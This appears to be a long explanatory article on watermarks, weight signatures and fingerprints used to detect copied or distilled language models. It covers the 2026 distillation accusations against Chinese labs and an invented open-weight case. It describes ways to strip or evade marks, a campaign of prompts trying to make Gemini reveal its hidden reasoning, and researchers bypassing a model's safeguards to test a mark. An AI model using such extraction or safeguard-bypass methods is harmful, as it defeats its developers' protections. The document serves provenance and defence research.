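A thief who knows about the signature has better ways to attack it than fine-tuning at random. Since many settings of the weights compute the same function, the thief can switch to another one without making the model less capable. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three such attacks on language models: reordering the weights, rescaling them, and multiplying certain pairs of weight matrices by matrices that cancel out. Uchida's averaging protects against reordering the marked layer's own filters, but reordering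 the filters of the layer before it scrambles the list *w*. According to *RIGA* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum showed that a thief can easily detect Uchida's signature and remove it by overwriting. Fernandez and colleagues concede that a customer who knows their method can erase the identifier. The owner could still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy by comparing its weights with the original, but couldn't tell which customer had leaked it.

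A signature can also help an owner decide whether a suspect model is a copy or a student. Suppose the owner sells a model with both a weight signature and an output watermark trained into its weights. If the suspect's weights match the signature, someone copied the file. If the suspect writes watermarked text but its weights match only about half the signature's bits, it is probably a student, unless a thief has scrambled the weights. The owner can check for scrambling by trying to align the suspect's weights with the original's, which should work for a reordered copy and fail for a student trained from scratch.

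## Fingerprints: secret questions and a teacher's own habits

An owner can test for a fingerprint through an API, which isn't possible with most weight signatures. Implanted fingerprints, such as a fixed reply to a secret question, seldom pass to a student model. A teacher's natural habits do pass on, but so faintly that they are hard to distinguish from the resemblance between any two modern models.

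### A set answer to a secret question

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, implanted fingerprints in image classifiers. They collected 100 abstract pictures that belong to no class and labelled each with a random class, such as "automobile". During training they added two of these pictures to every batch of 100 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the fingerprinted classifier gave the assigned class for all 100 pictures, while one without the fingerprint did so for 7. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 93.8% with the fingerprint and 93.4% without it.

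An owner could cheat by inventing the pictures after seeing how a suspect model classifies them. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment beforehand. This record reveals nothing until the owner opens it, and the owner can't change it.

The fingerprint held up well when Adi and colleagues trained the marked classifier further. Their formal definition of durability doesn't cover someone who trains a new model from scratch with unlimited correct labels, since no mark could survive that. Distillation is similar, with the teacher supplying the labels, and they did not test it.

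*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) applied the idea to chatbots. Each secret question is a random jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten questions have the same answer, the Japanese word for "hedgehog". The owner trains the model on these ten pairs and fifty ordinary instructions, which takes less than a minute for a model with 13 billion parameters. The paper covers fine-tuned copies and leaves detecting distillation to watermarks.

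### Why a student never meets the question

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show how a copy loses such a mark, using a network small enough to write out. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever $x_2 = -1$, an input that no ordinary user would send. This formula does both:

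$$y = \sigma\big(R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1\big)$$

*R* replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ gives an answer of 1 when the total is positive and 0 when it is negative. For ordinary inputs the total is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, as intended. At $x_2 = -1$ the total is $x_1$, so the answer is 1.

A thief who asks only about ordinary inputs gets a copy whose total is about $0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1$. This is almost exactly right for ordinary inputs, but at $x_2 = -1$ the $R(x_2)$ term is zero and the total is at most −0.04, so the copy answers 0. The thief's data would have looked the same if the original network had no secret.

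The odds are just as poor for a secret phrase in a chatbot. Suppose one ordinary prompt in a billion contains the phrase, which is a high estimate for a jumble of Chinese characters and Pokémon names. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says three laboratories drew from Claude would then contain an average of 0.016 examples, with a 98.4% chance of none. If one prompt in a million had the phrase, there would be about 16 examples, or 0.0001% of the data.

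Experiments on hidden behaviours include the trigger in a far larger share of training prompts. In *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), 150 of the 3,000 prompts (5%) contained it. Even then, comparison models in the Llama and Gemma families learned one such behaviour almost as well as the distilled students did, so the teacher added little to what models could learn from the examples alone. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that hidden behaviours produced by earlier methods mostly don't pass to students, because their triggers rarely occur in ordinary text.

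An owner could pick a more common phrase, but then paying customers would keep getting "hedgehog" as an answer. Questions that merely resemble the secret one don't help either, because they don't trigger a good fingerprint. If they did, users could guess the secret question.

### Tying the mark to ordinary answers

Jia and colleagues looked inside a classifier with an ordinary secret-picture mark and found that marked and unmarked pictures activated different neurons, almost as if the network contained two models. They designed a mark that makes the two kinds of picture share neurons. The owner takes pictures of one class, adds a small trigger such as a white square, and labels them as another class, the target. Training then uses an extra term, the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of points mix:

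$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\; y_j = y_i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2/T}}$$

Each $x_i$ is the network's internal representation of a picture, $y_i$ indicates whether the picture is marked or an ordinary member of the target class, and *T* sets how much more near neighbours count than distant ones. If the two groups form separate clusters, the fraction is close to 1 and *S* is close to 0. If two groups of equal size overlap completely, the fraction is about one half and *S* is about 0.69. The owner subtracts a multiple of *S* from the usual error, so training pushes the two groups to overlap.

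This time the researchers did test copying. The thief knew the teacher's architecture, had the teacher label its own training data, and trained a student on the labeled data. The table shows how often teacher and student gave the marked answer, in percentage points above the rate for an unmarked model.

| Data | Ordinary mark: teacher | Ordinary mark: student | Entangled mark: teacher | Entangled mark: student |
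|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0 | 0.3 | 99.9 | 65.7 |
| Clothing | 98.8 | 9.0 | 87.8 | 58.1 |
| Clothing, deeper network | 75.6 | 5.7 | 94.2 | 24.6 |
| Spoken words | 98.7 | 3.6 | 96.5 | 41.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.9 | 7.8 | 25.7 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 8.4 | 8.3 | 67.9 | 21.6 |

Students kept an average of 38.4 points of the entangled mark and 5.8 of the ordinary one. The comparison is less informative for photographs, because the teacher had barely learned the ordinary mark there. Results also varied widely between runs, and the CIFAR-10 student's 18.7 points had a standard deviation of 12. The entangled mark lowered the teacher's accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by about 3 at worst.

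Even a weak mark is easy to confirm with enough queries. Suppose a student gives the marked answer 18.7% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Then 100 queries yield a *z* of about 2.9, and 280 yield about 4.9.

Shared neurons can't be the whole explanation, because a separately trained student has neurons of its own. The mark must somehow alter the teacher's answers to ordinary pictures, and a student distilled on different pictures might pick up less of the mark. The experiment covers only small classifiers, and the students had the same architecture and training data as their teachers, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

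### A topic in place of a phrase

The owner of a language model can make the secret question common by using a broad category of prompts. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained models to write with the green-list watermark when the prompt is in French and to write normally otherwise. On French text, they used Gu and colleagues' method of training on watermarked probabilities (*k* = 1, δ = 4, γ = 0.25). On other text, they penalized the model whenever it gave a token a higher probability than the original model did.

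To check a suspect model, the owner sends it 1,000 French prompts, joins the answers and counts green tokens, with a threshold that allows one false alarm in a thousand. This costs an estimated $0.20 at GPT-5 prices. In three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, every check found the fingerprint after each of 25 common changes, including fine-tuning, deleting half of the weights, and having another model paraphrase the answers. The fingerprint also survived further training on French conversations.

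Instructional fingerprints did much worse in the same tests. In 17 of 18 fine-tuning runs, at least one of five checks failed to detect them, although *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* had reported that they persist. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted the method to models that were already trained to follow instructions, which may explain some of the difference.

Marking made the French answers worse. An AI judge gave the largest model's French answers 4.8 out of 10, down from 6.9, while the model's scores on general and mathematical questions barely moved. One marked answer about a dripping tap used an English word in a French phrase, "un little tube PVC".

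The researchers distilled the watermark into the model they wanted to protect but did not train a new student on that model's answers. The Llama experiment suggests that the watermark could pass to such a student. If 1% of 16 million exchanges were in French and each answer had 200 tokens, the student would train on 32 million watermarked tokens, more than twice as many as in the Llama experiment. The watermark would also have a stronger bias and a shorter window. A distiller who wanted only English programming answers would collect no watermarked tokens.

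The owner therefore has to guess a subject that distillers want, and mathematics is an obvious candidate. Gloaguen and colleagues marked a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics and could still detect the fingerprint with 1,000 questions, but accuracy on GSM8K's word problems fell from 61% to 56%. The green-list signal builds up more slowly in mathematics than in French conversation. A distiller who worked out the subject could also get those answers from another teacher.

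They also tied the mark to harmful content. When they bypassed the model's safeguards, the detector flagged half of its harmful answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, and almost none of its ordinary ones. A student trained on answers to everyday questions would not be exposed to this mark.

### Invented families and forgotten facts

Newer fingerprints avoid odd questions and fixed replies, which filters can spot, but their tests still concern altered copies.

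In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) teach a model private facts. They invented two families with a total of six members and trained the model on more than 300 short texts they wrote about the members' jobs, habits and relations. To test a suspect model later, the owner gives it the first half of a text and measures how many words its continuation shares with the real second half. The score is the probability that a private text gets a better match than a control text, so 50% is no better than guessing.

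Freshly marked models scored 100%, and an unmarked one scored 55%. After fine-tuning, the scores ranged from 62%, close to the unmarked model's, to 100%, depending on the model and the data. Merging with another model did almost no damage. Xu and colleagues did not test distillation, but a student is unlikely to learn these facts, since a distiller has no reason to ask about invented people.

Another method instead makes the model forget certain answers. In *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose 100 questions that a model answered confidently and consistently, then trained it to stop giving those answers. A suspect model that also fails to give them shows the fingerprint. Probability-based detection fell from 100% to 87% after 1,000 steps of further training, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000, because the model gradually recovered the missing answers.

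This mark is unpromising for catching students. A distiller's base model can probably answer many of the questions already, and training it on the teacher's replies to other questions is no reason for it to lose that ability. But a small model that could never answer them might look marked. The researchers set their thresholds so that the unmarked models they tried almost never triggered a false alarm, but those models had seven or eight billion parameters, and many students are smaller.

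### Habits that nobody planted

Every model has habits of wording, layout and length that its makers never intended as identifying marks. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a simple classifier to tell which of eight models had written an answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after another model had paraphrased the answers and the researchers had removed the formatting, punctuation, and opening and closing words.

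If students inherited all of these habits, the classifier would confuse them with their teachers. It usually told them apart, choosing correctly between a teacher and its student 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair, where guessing would give 50%. So a tool that recognises a teacher's own text may well miss its students. The students could still have inherited some habits, because a student can differ visibly from its teacher and still resemble it more than other models do.

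The classifier also has to pick one of the eight models it was trained to recognize, even when the text comes from a different model. It did poorly on tasks that leave little freedom, with 36% accuracy on rewriting a given text compared with 95% on arguments and advice.

Shared mistakes can look like better evidence than shared correct answers, because there are more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose two models both get the same 300 multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If each model chose among the wrong options independently and at random, they would match on about 100 questions, with a standard deviation of about 8. A match on 140 would give a *z* of 4.9. But a misconception that is common on the web would push any two models toward the same option, so the calculation rules out coincidence but not a shared source, such as the same web text.

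The same problem affects the clue that gets the most attention, a model giving a rival's name when asked what it is. The model may have learned the name from the rival's answers, or just as easily from chatbot conversations that people posted online.

### Measuring a student against its teacher's preferences

A better approach is to ask whether a suspect resembles one teacher more than comparable models do. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, do this for models that answer questions about images. They assume that a student's answers will look likely to the teacher it learned from. The test works as follows:

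1. Send the suspect a set of questions and collect its answers. The tester needs only the text.
2. Have the suspected teacher compute the probability *p* of each token in an answer, convert it to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and average over the answer. A token with probability 0.5 scores 0, and one with 0.9 scores 2.2.
3. Do the same for answers to the same question from four reference models that never learned from the teacher, and subtract their average from the suspect's score.
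4. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the positive ones.

With 200 questions, the ranks add up to 20,100. If positive and negative differences were equally likely at every size, the ranks of the positive ones would add up to about 10,050, with a standard deviation of 820. A sum of 12,000 would give a *z* of 2.4 and a p-value of about 0.009.

Huang and colleagues trained 64 students, one for each combination of four teachers, four data sets and four small base models. The older fingerprinting methods they tried, which were built to recognise altered copies, did no better than chance on these students. One method that uses a model's weights had scored 0.98 at separating copies from unrelated models, where 0.5 is guessing, but it scored 0.49 on the students. Their new test scored 0.85 on the students.

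That score overstates how useful the test is when a false accusation would do serious harm. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the test caught 33% of students. The figure fell to 12% when the suspect model ran under a different system prompt, 18.5% when it could look up documents and 10% when its sampling settings changed. Companies normally control all of these settings. Like Chang and colleagues' gradient test, this test also requires questions close to those the distiller used.

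Suppose an owner screens 100 models, five of which learned from the owner's model. At 33% detection and 1% false alarms, the test would flag on average about 1.6 of the five and 0.95 of the other 95, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. At 12% detection, about three in five would be wrong.

### Resemblance without distillation

More data doesn't remove one cause of these false alarms. Developers train on much the same web pages, public collections of instructions and, increasingly, AI-written text that others have posted, so two models can prefer the same phrases even if neither learned directly from the other. Huang and colleagues' test uses reference models to correct for this overlap, and for questions so easy that every model gives the same answer, but they can correct only for what they share with the suspect. If an innocent company trained on a public collection full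 of the teacher's answers and the makers of the reference models didn't, its model will score higher than the reference models.

A small p-value does not prove distillation. The test checks whether the suspect's answers suit the teacher better than the references' answers do, and distillation is only one possible reason. Suppose shared data shifts an innocent model's score by a tenth of the standard deviation between questions. With 200 questions, *z* would be about 1.4, too low to count as proof, but with 10,000 questions it would be about 10. A watermark test avoids this problem because its key is random.

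Rawat and colleagues compared the suspect with its own earlier version, which removes much of the shared background. But the comparison still picks up whatever the suspect learned from public data between the two versions, which may include conversations that the teacher's users posted online.

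## Identifying who distilled a model: the 2026 campaigns

In 2026 three American AI companies and three US government agencies publicly described campaigns to distill American models. None of the six appears to have cited a watermark or fingerprint in a student model as evidence. They identified the distillers from the accounts that queried the American models.

### What the accusers saw

On 12 February OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers for distillation automatically. Just Security traces the suspicion to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with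 DeepSeek draw large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

On the same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and these prompts tried to make the model write out all of it in the language of the prompt. Because the questions covered many kinds of task, Google inferred that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It named no company or country, and said such attempts came from researchers and private companies around the world. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the same House committee in April, nevertheless counted Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms.

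Anthropic gave the most detail, on 23 February.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | What linked the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
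| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The MiniMax evidence is the most persuasive of the three, because Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

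In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026). By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi. The largest campaign was the one linked to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

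The US government's fullest statement is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government was probably aware, and they list the American models each firm used and the skills it sought.

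These lists give the agencies' conclusions without the records an outsider would need to check them, and some entries are odd. The agencies date DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any Claude model on the list. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3. Moonshot's list has separate entries for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same image generator.

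The warning signs the agencies recommend looking for are all in the traffic. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists uninterrupted use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, groups of accounts that act together, and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

Such evidence can show that people at a company collected a rival's answers, but not that the answers went into a particular model. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, and developers often query a competitor's model to compare it with theirs. Anthropic bases its inference on the content and repetition of the prompts, which make ordinary use an unlikely explanation for millions of exchanges. Ordinary use is harder to rule out for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which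 were less than 1% of the total.

Account evidence may also become scarcer. The resellers strip out information about their users, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate in April that the leading companies' efforts to detect misuse in general have had "mixed success".

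### The replies from China

DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to questions about OpenAI's letter, and none of the six firms immediately responded to questions about the agencies' advisory. In April the Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and in September its spokesperson Liu Chang called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. China's commerce ministry denied the charges and countered that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as part of a longer American campaign over stolen intellectual property, and predicts that export controls and sanctions will next target models and algorithms more directly.

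None of these replies addresses the metadata or the payment records. But the accusers haven't published them, so readers have to decide whom to trust. A mark in the student model would be evidence that others could check for themselves, even after the accounts were gone.

### Five premises

Suppose that an owner tests a rival's model for its watermark and the result is positive. To conclude "this company distilled our model", the owner needs all of the following:

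1. The teacher's answers carried the mark when the company collected them.
2. The student learned the mark from those answers.
3. The test rarely comes out positive for models that never trained on marked answers.
4. The marked answers did not reach the student by an innocent route.
5. Someone other than the accuser can check the key and the test.

If the test is sound, a positive result is good evidence that marked answers existed and that the student learned from them. These two conditions matter mostly before the test, because it can't work without them. After a positive result, the dispute would be about false alarms, innocent ways the student could have picked up the mark, and the key.

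### Which answers carried a mark

A watermark test could not show who was behind the campaigns that Anthropic described in February. Anthropic announced Claude's watermark on 14 August 2026, for future models first and older ones over the following months, and the exchanges in the table all took place more than five months earlier. A positive result for a student trained only on those answers would be a false alarm, so such models are useful for checking the test.

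Gemini could be an exception, because Google put its watermark into the Gemini chatbots in 2024 and the agencies list several Gemini models among those distilled. But distillers mostly used APIs and resellers, which the chatbot watermark may not cover. Google holds the watermark key, and in February it reported no test for the watermark.

Claude's answers are now watermarked, but a model distilled from them may learn little of the watermark. The firms mainly wanted coding and tool-use data, which offer few free word choices for embedding a watermark. They also drew on many teachers. The agencies list twelve models from four American companies for DeepSeek and eighteen entries for Moonshot. If a firm took equal amounts from four companies and trained on nothing else, each company's marked text would make up 25% of the training data. That is far below the 75% at which Chang and colleagues'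 gradient test reliably detected students from their answers alone.

The agencies' advice could weaken the evidence further. They suggest that providers secretly vary their answers to suspected distillers, introduce stylistic inconsistencies, add noise or switch the accounts to a less capable model. A provider that wants to prove distillation later would have to keep watermarking the altered answers and keep a record of them. The agencies say distillers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a watermark that makes the answers noticeably worse is likely to be noticed.

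### False alarms and repeated attempts

Even a test with an exact p-value can raise too many false alarms under an unlucky key, but the owner can find this out by checking the key on older models.

Outsiders can't easily know how many tests the owner ran before announcing a result. The owner can choose the subject of the questions, the system prompt, the weighting of tokens and the version of the suspect model. If an owner tries twenty combinations on an innocent model, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one comes out positive is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, if the results are independent. The remedy is to publish the procedure and the threshold before running the test, as medical researchers do for drug trials.

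### Innocent routes

A small p-value doesn't show how the marked text reached the student, and since August there have been more and more ways.

The largest source of marked Claude text other than distillation is the web. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, and customers publish what Claude writes for them. If 0.1% of a web collection of 10 trillion tokens were marked Claude text, it would contain 10 billion marked tokens, about as many as MiniMax's 13 million exchanges at 800 tokens each. A company that never opened a Claude account could thus train on as much marked text as one that distilled Claude on an industrial scale. Because the marked text would be spread far more thinly, a student that saw it in pre-training would probably keep a weaker trace than one fine-tuned only on marked text, but how much weaker is unknown. Models from before August 2026 can't serve as controls, because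 the web data they learned from contained almost none of this text. The right controls are recent models whose makers used similar web data and are known not to have distilled Claude, but an owner may not find any.

Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) also describes model developers who buy logs of legitimate users' chats from third-party services that run on Western models. A model trained on logs from Claude would be Claude's student, so a positive test would be correct even though the model's maker had not run any fraudulent accounts. Whether this route is innocent depends on what the buyer knew.

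A model could also inherit the mark indirectly, by training on the output of another distilled model. Tom's Hardware relays a claim by the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American company, generated some early training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training its Kimi models on Claude. If Moonshot trained on watermarked Claude answers today, a model trained as Inkling reportedly was could inherit a faint trace of Claude's key even if its developer never queried Claude. The trace would weaken at each step, but a test on enough tokens can detect a share of green tokens only one percentage point above chance. A model built from Kimi's published weights would inherit the trace directly.

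An owner can narrow this down with account records. Suppose Anthropic kept every answer it sent to a group of suspicious accounts. It could run those answers and a similar set sent to other customers through the suspect model, then compare the strength of the mark. Neither set was public, so if the mark were much stronger on the first, ordinary web text would be a poor explanation. The mark would show that the suspect model learned from the answers, and the account records would show who collected them.

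The comparison works best with the suspect model's token probabilities, which an API may not reveal. A proxy service that resells Claude could also keep its customers' conversations and sell them, so the answers on file may have reached several buyers. A separate watermark key for each suspicious account wouldn't solve the resale problem, although it would make the web an even less likely source. It would also require Anthropic to give up its promise that the watermark can't be traced to a person or organisation.

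### A key that only the accuser holds

A watermark test requires a secret key held by the company making the accusation. If that company could choose the key after seeing the rival's answers, it could incriminate anybody by trying enough keys. Among a million random keys, about one will give an innocent model a p-value of one in a million or less.

The company can prevent this by publishing a cryptographic commitment to the key, like the one Adi and colleagues proposed for secret pictures, when the watermark goes into service. If a dispute arises, the company gives the key in confidence to an independent examiner, who checks that it matches the commitment. The examiner then collects answers from the suspect model and from several models that can't have learned the watermark, and has someone run the test without knowing which model gave which answers. If the suspect is an open-weight model,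 as many of the leading Chinese ones are, the examiner can also keep a copy so that others can repeat the test on the same weights.

Each time the owner shares a key, it becomes less secret, and anyone who has it can write text that passes for Claude's or remove the mark from text that Claude wrote. The owner could retire the key after the dispute, but the detector would still need it to check older texts, and each additional key adds to the chance of a false alarm. A cryptographic proof that the test ran correctly might be better because it wouldn't reveal the key, but proving a calculation that involves a large model and hundreds of thousands of tokens could take a lot of computation.

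A commitment also doesn't prevent an owner from planting evidence. A company could publish large amounts of its own marked text where rivals are likely to collect it, then test their models for the mark. An examiner would have to check what the company had released as well as what a rival had collected.

Current arrangements don't go this far. The organisations that Anthropic allows to use its detector don't get the key, so they can't try decoy keys or run the more sensitive tests on a model. They could submit a suspect model's answers, but they would have to trust Anthropic's result.

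### When the test finds nothing

A test that finds no watermark would rarely help an accused company's defence much. The company may have collected the teacher's answers before the watermarking began, used them for a subject that the tester didn't ask about, or had another model rewrite them. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that students can keep much of the teacher's ability while losing the watermark.

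A clean result is stronger evidence that a company didn't distill the marked teacher when the test catches more of the students that did. Across the 24 kinds of student that Chang and colleagues tried, counting tokens in the answers caught 7% and the gradient test caught 65%. If the chance that the company distilled the teacher starts at 50% and each test has a 1% false alarm rate, a clean result lowers that chance to 48% with the token count and 26% with the gradient test. Those students had trained only on marked traces, so both results would mean less for a company that mixed in other data.

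An innocent company would do better to open its training records to an examiner, but it may be reluctant because the records could reveal its methods or other data it had no right to use.

### Terms of service, theft and sanctions

The accusers' clearest legal claim is breach of contract. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that distilling Gemini without permission violates Google's terms of service and may lead to takedowns and legal action. Anthropic alleges that the laboratories violated its terms and its ban on access from China. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused them of violating corporate law, but Anthropic did not make that accusation in its post.

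A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so the owner must show that the company, or someone acting for it, opened the accounts. A mark in the student model helps show that the company trained a competing model on the answers, but not who opened the accounts. The same positive test would establish much less against a developer who bought chat logs and may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic says its watermark implies nothing about who owns a text and doesn't change a user's rights, so a customer who had the right to sell a conversation still has it.

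Google also calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft, but it only loosely resembles earlier theft cases. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That charge concerned information the company kept private, while a distiller trains on answers the company sent out. A watermark in the student model would prove that it learned from such answers, but a court would still have to decide whether anything in them was secret.

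Congress may simplify the question by penalising distillation directly. Shepard reported that lawmakers were considering such measures in September, but none had come into force. Lawmakers would have to specify which training is forbidden. The list for Moonshot in the agencies' advisory includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download, so a developer could train on its answers without an OpenAI account.

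## An open-weight model with safeguards, distilled by someone who holds it

Anthropic could identify the distillers it accused because they needed accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on rented computers and train a student on its answers without the developer getting any record of it. Any evidence of where the student came from therefore has to be in the student itself.

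In this invented case, a developer publishes a chat model with eight billion parameters and two safeguards. The developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests in a way that further training doesn't easily undo, and kept certain biology texts out of the training data so that the model knows little about that subject. Months later, a smaller model of a different design appears behind an API. Its answers resemble the published model's, but it doesn't refuse dangerous requests.

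To compare the marks, suppose the developer used one of each kind. On the developer's website, the sampling program adds a green-list watermark, and a hidden instruction makes the model end its answers with a question, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The published weights contain a 256-bit signature, a fixed reply to a secret question, and a green-list watermark that the developer trained into them with Gu and colleagues' method (*k* = 1).

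### From the published file to the student

The two marks from the website are missing from the published file. Whoever runs a model chooses how to draw tokens from its probabilities, and the developer's sampling program isn't part of the weights. The developer could publish the program too, but couldn't make anyone use it. Gu and colleagues point out that a user might drop the watermark by accident, because the software that runs the model may not support it. In *TextSeal*, all three watermarks passed to the student models, but the researchers ran the teacher themselves with watermarking switched on.

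The hidden instruction disappears for a similar reason. The developer's server adds it to each conversation, and a distiller who runs the model without it gets answers without the closing question. The download also doesn't include a filter that screens requests on the server.

The distiller may alter the copy, perhaps by storing each weight in four bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The signature would probably survive this. The secret question is more fragile, but that doesn't affect the student.

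Next the copy answers tens of thousands of ordinary prompts. As Karim and colleagues stress, the student can inherit only what appears in these answers. The signature doesn't appear, because it can be read only from the parameter file, and neither does the response to the secret question, because no ordinary prompt contains that question. The green list in the weights does appear, because the model's own probabilities favour green tokens under any ordinary sampling program. If the developer had limited that watermark to French, like the fingerprint by Gloaguen and colleagues, it would appear only if the distiller asked for French.

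| Mark | Downloaded file | Altered copy | Training data | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added by the developer's server | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Closing question from a hidden instruction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Signature in the weights | Present | Usually present | Absent | Absent |
| Fixed reply to a secret question | Present | Often lost | Absent | Absent |
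| Green list in the weights, French only | Present | Usually present | In French answers only | Possible if the data include French |
| Green list in the weights, all answers | Present | Present, weaker after retraining | Present | Probably a trace |
| Natural habits of wording | Present | Mostly present | Present | Faint, weak as evidence |

We can roughly estimate the strength of that trace from Gu and colleagues' results. Green tokens made up about 54% of their teacher's text and 41% of the text from a student trained on it, against 25% by chance, so the student kept a little over half of the excess. The published model in the invented case resembles their student trained on probabilities, which reached 44%. If the distiller's student kept the same fraction of its teacher's excess, its green share would be near 35%, and a single passage of 200 tokens would give a *z* of about 3.4. A real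 student would probably keep less, since Gu and colleagues trained theirs on 164 million tokens and a fainter bias takes more text to learn. But the developer can collect many responses from the API, and 45,000 tokens are enough to detect an excess of one percentage point.

Two experiments come close to this situation. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the teacher's watermark was in its weights, and the detector flagged about 80% of the texts written by a student from another model family. *GenoTrace* (2026) studied models that write DNA sequences. One teacher had learned the watermark by training on marked output, much like the published model here, and the detector flagged 95.3% of its student's sequences. The DNA experiments didn't establish that a watermark passes between models with different tokenizers, but it did in Gu and colleagues' experiments with text.

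### How long a watermark in the weights lasts

If the distiller doesn't modify the teacher, the answers they collect carry the watermark at full strength. The watermark's durability matters if the distiller modifies the teacher before collecting answers, or if the student is trained further afterwards.

The first systematic comparison, by Gloaguen and colleagues, found no method that was truly durable. Besides the green list, they tested a trained-in version of the scheme with a secret list of random scores, a method that adds a fixed preference for certain tokens to the output layer, and GaussMark. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector flagged 81–99% of passages from the unaltered models and 10–29% after 2,500 steps of training on web text.

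Newer methods try to slow this down. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *OpenMarkX* that a model forgets a green list because ordinary text contains many red tokens, and training on each one weakens the model's preference for green tokens. The mark persisted when they trained a marked model further on watermarked text, but ordinary text and text written to favour red tokens both erased it.

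Their method, OpenMark, trains the language model together with a small network that reads the previous ten words and scores every possible next token. Training the two together shifts the watermark rule toward one the model can learn. The language model also trains against the weight change that red-token text would cause, which reduces the damage that change does to the watermark.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B as the share of 200-token passages detected. They set the detection threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would exceed it.

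| Alteration | Green list, Gu and colleagues' method | OpenMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 92% |
| Weights stored in four bits | 74–83% | 79–91% |
| Half of the weights deleted | 66–74% | 84–89% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 12% | 28% |
| 300 steps of mathematics training | 20% | 43% |
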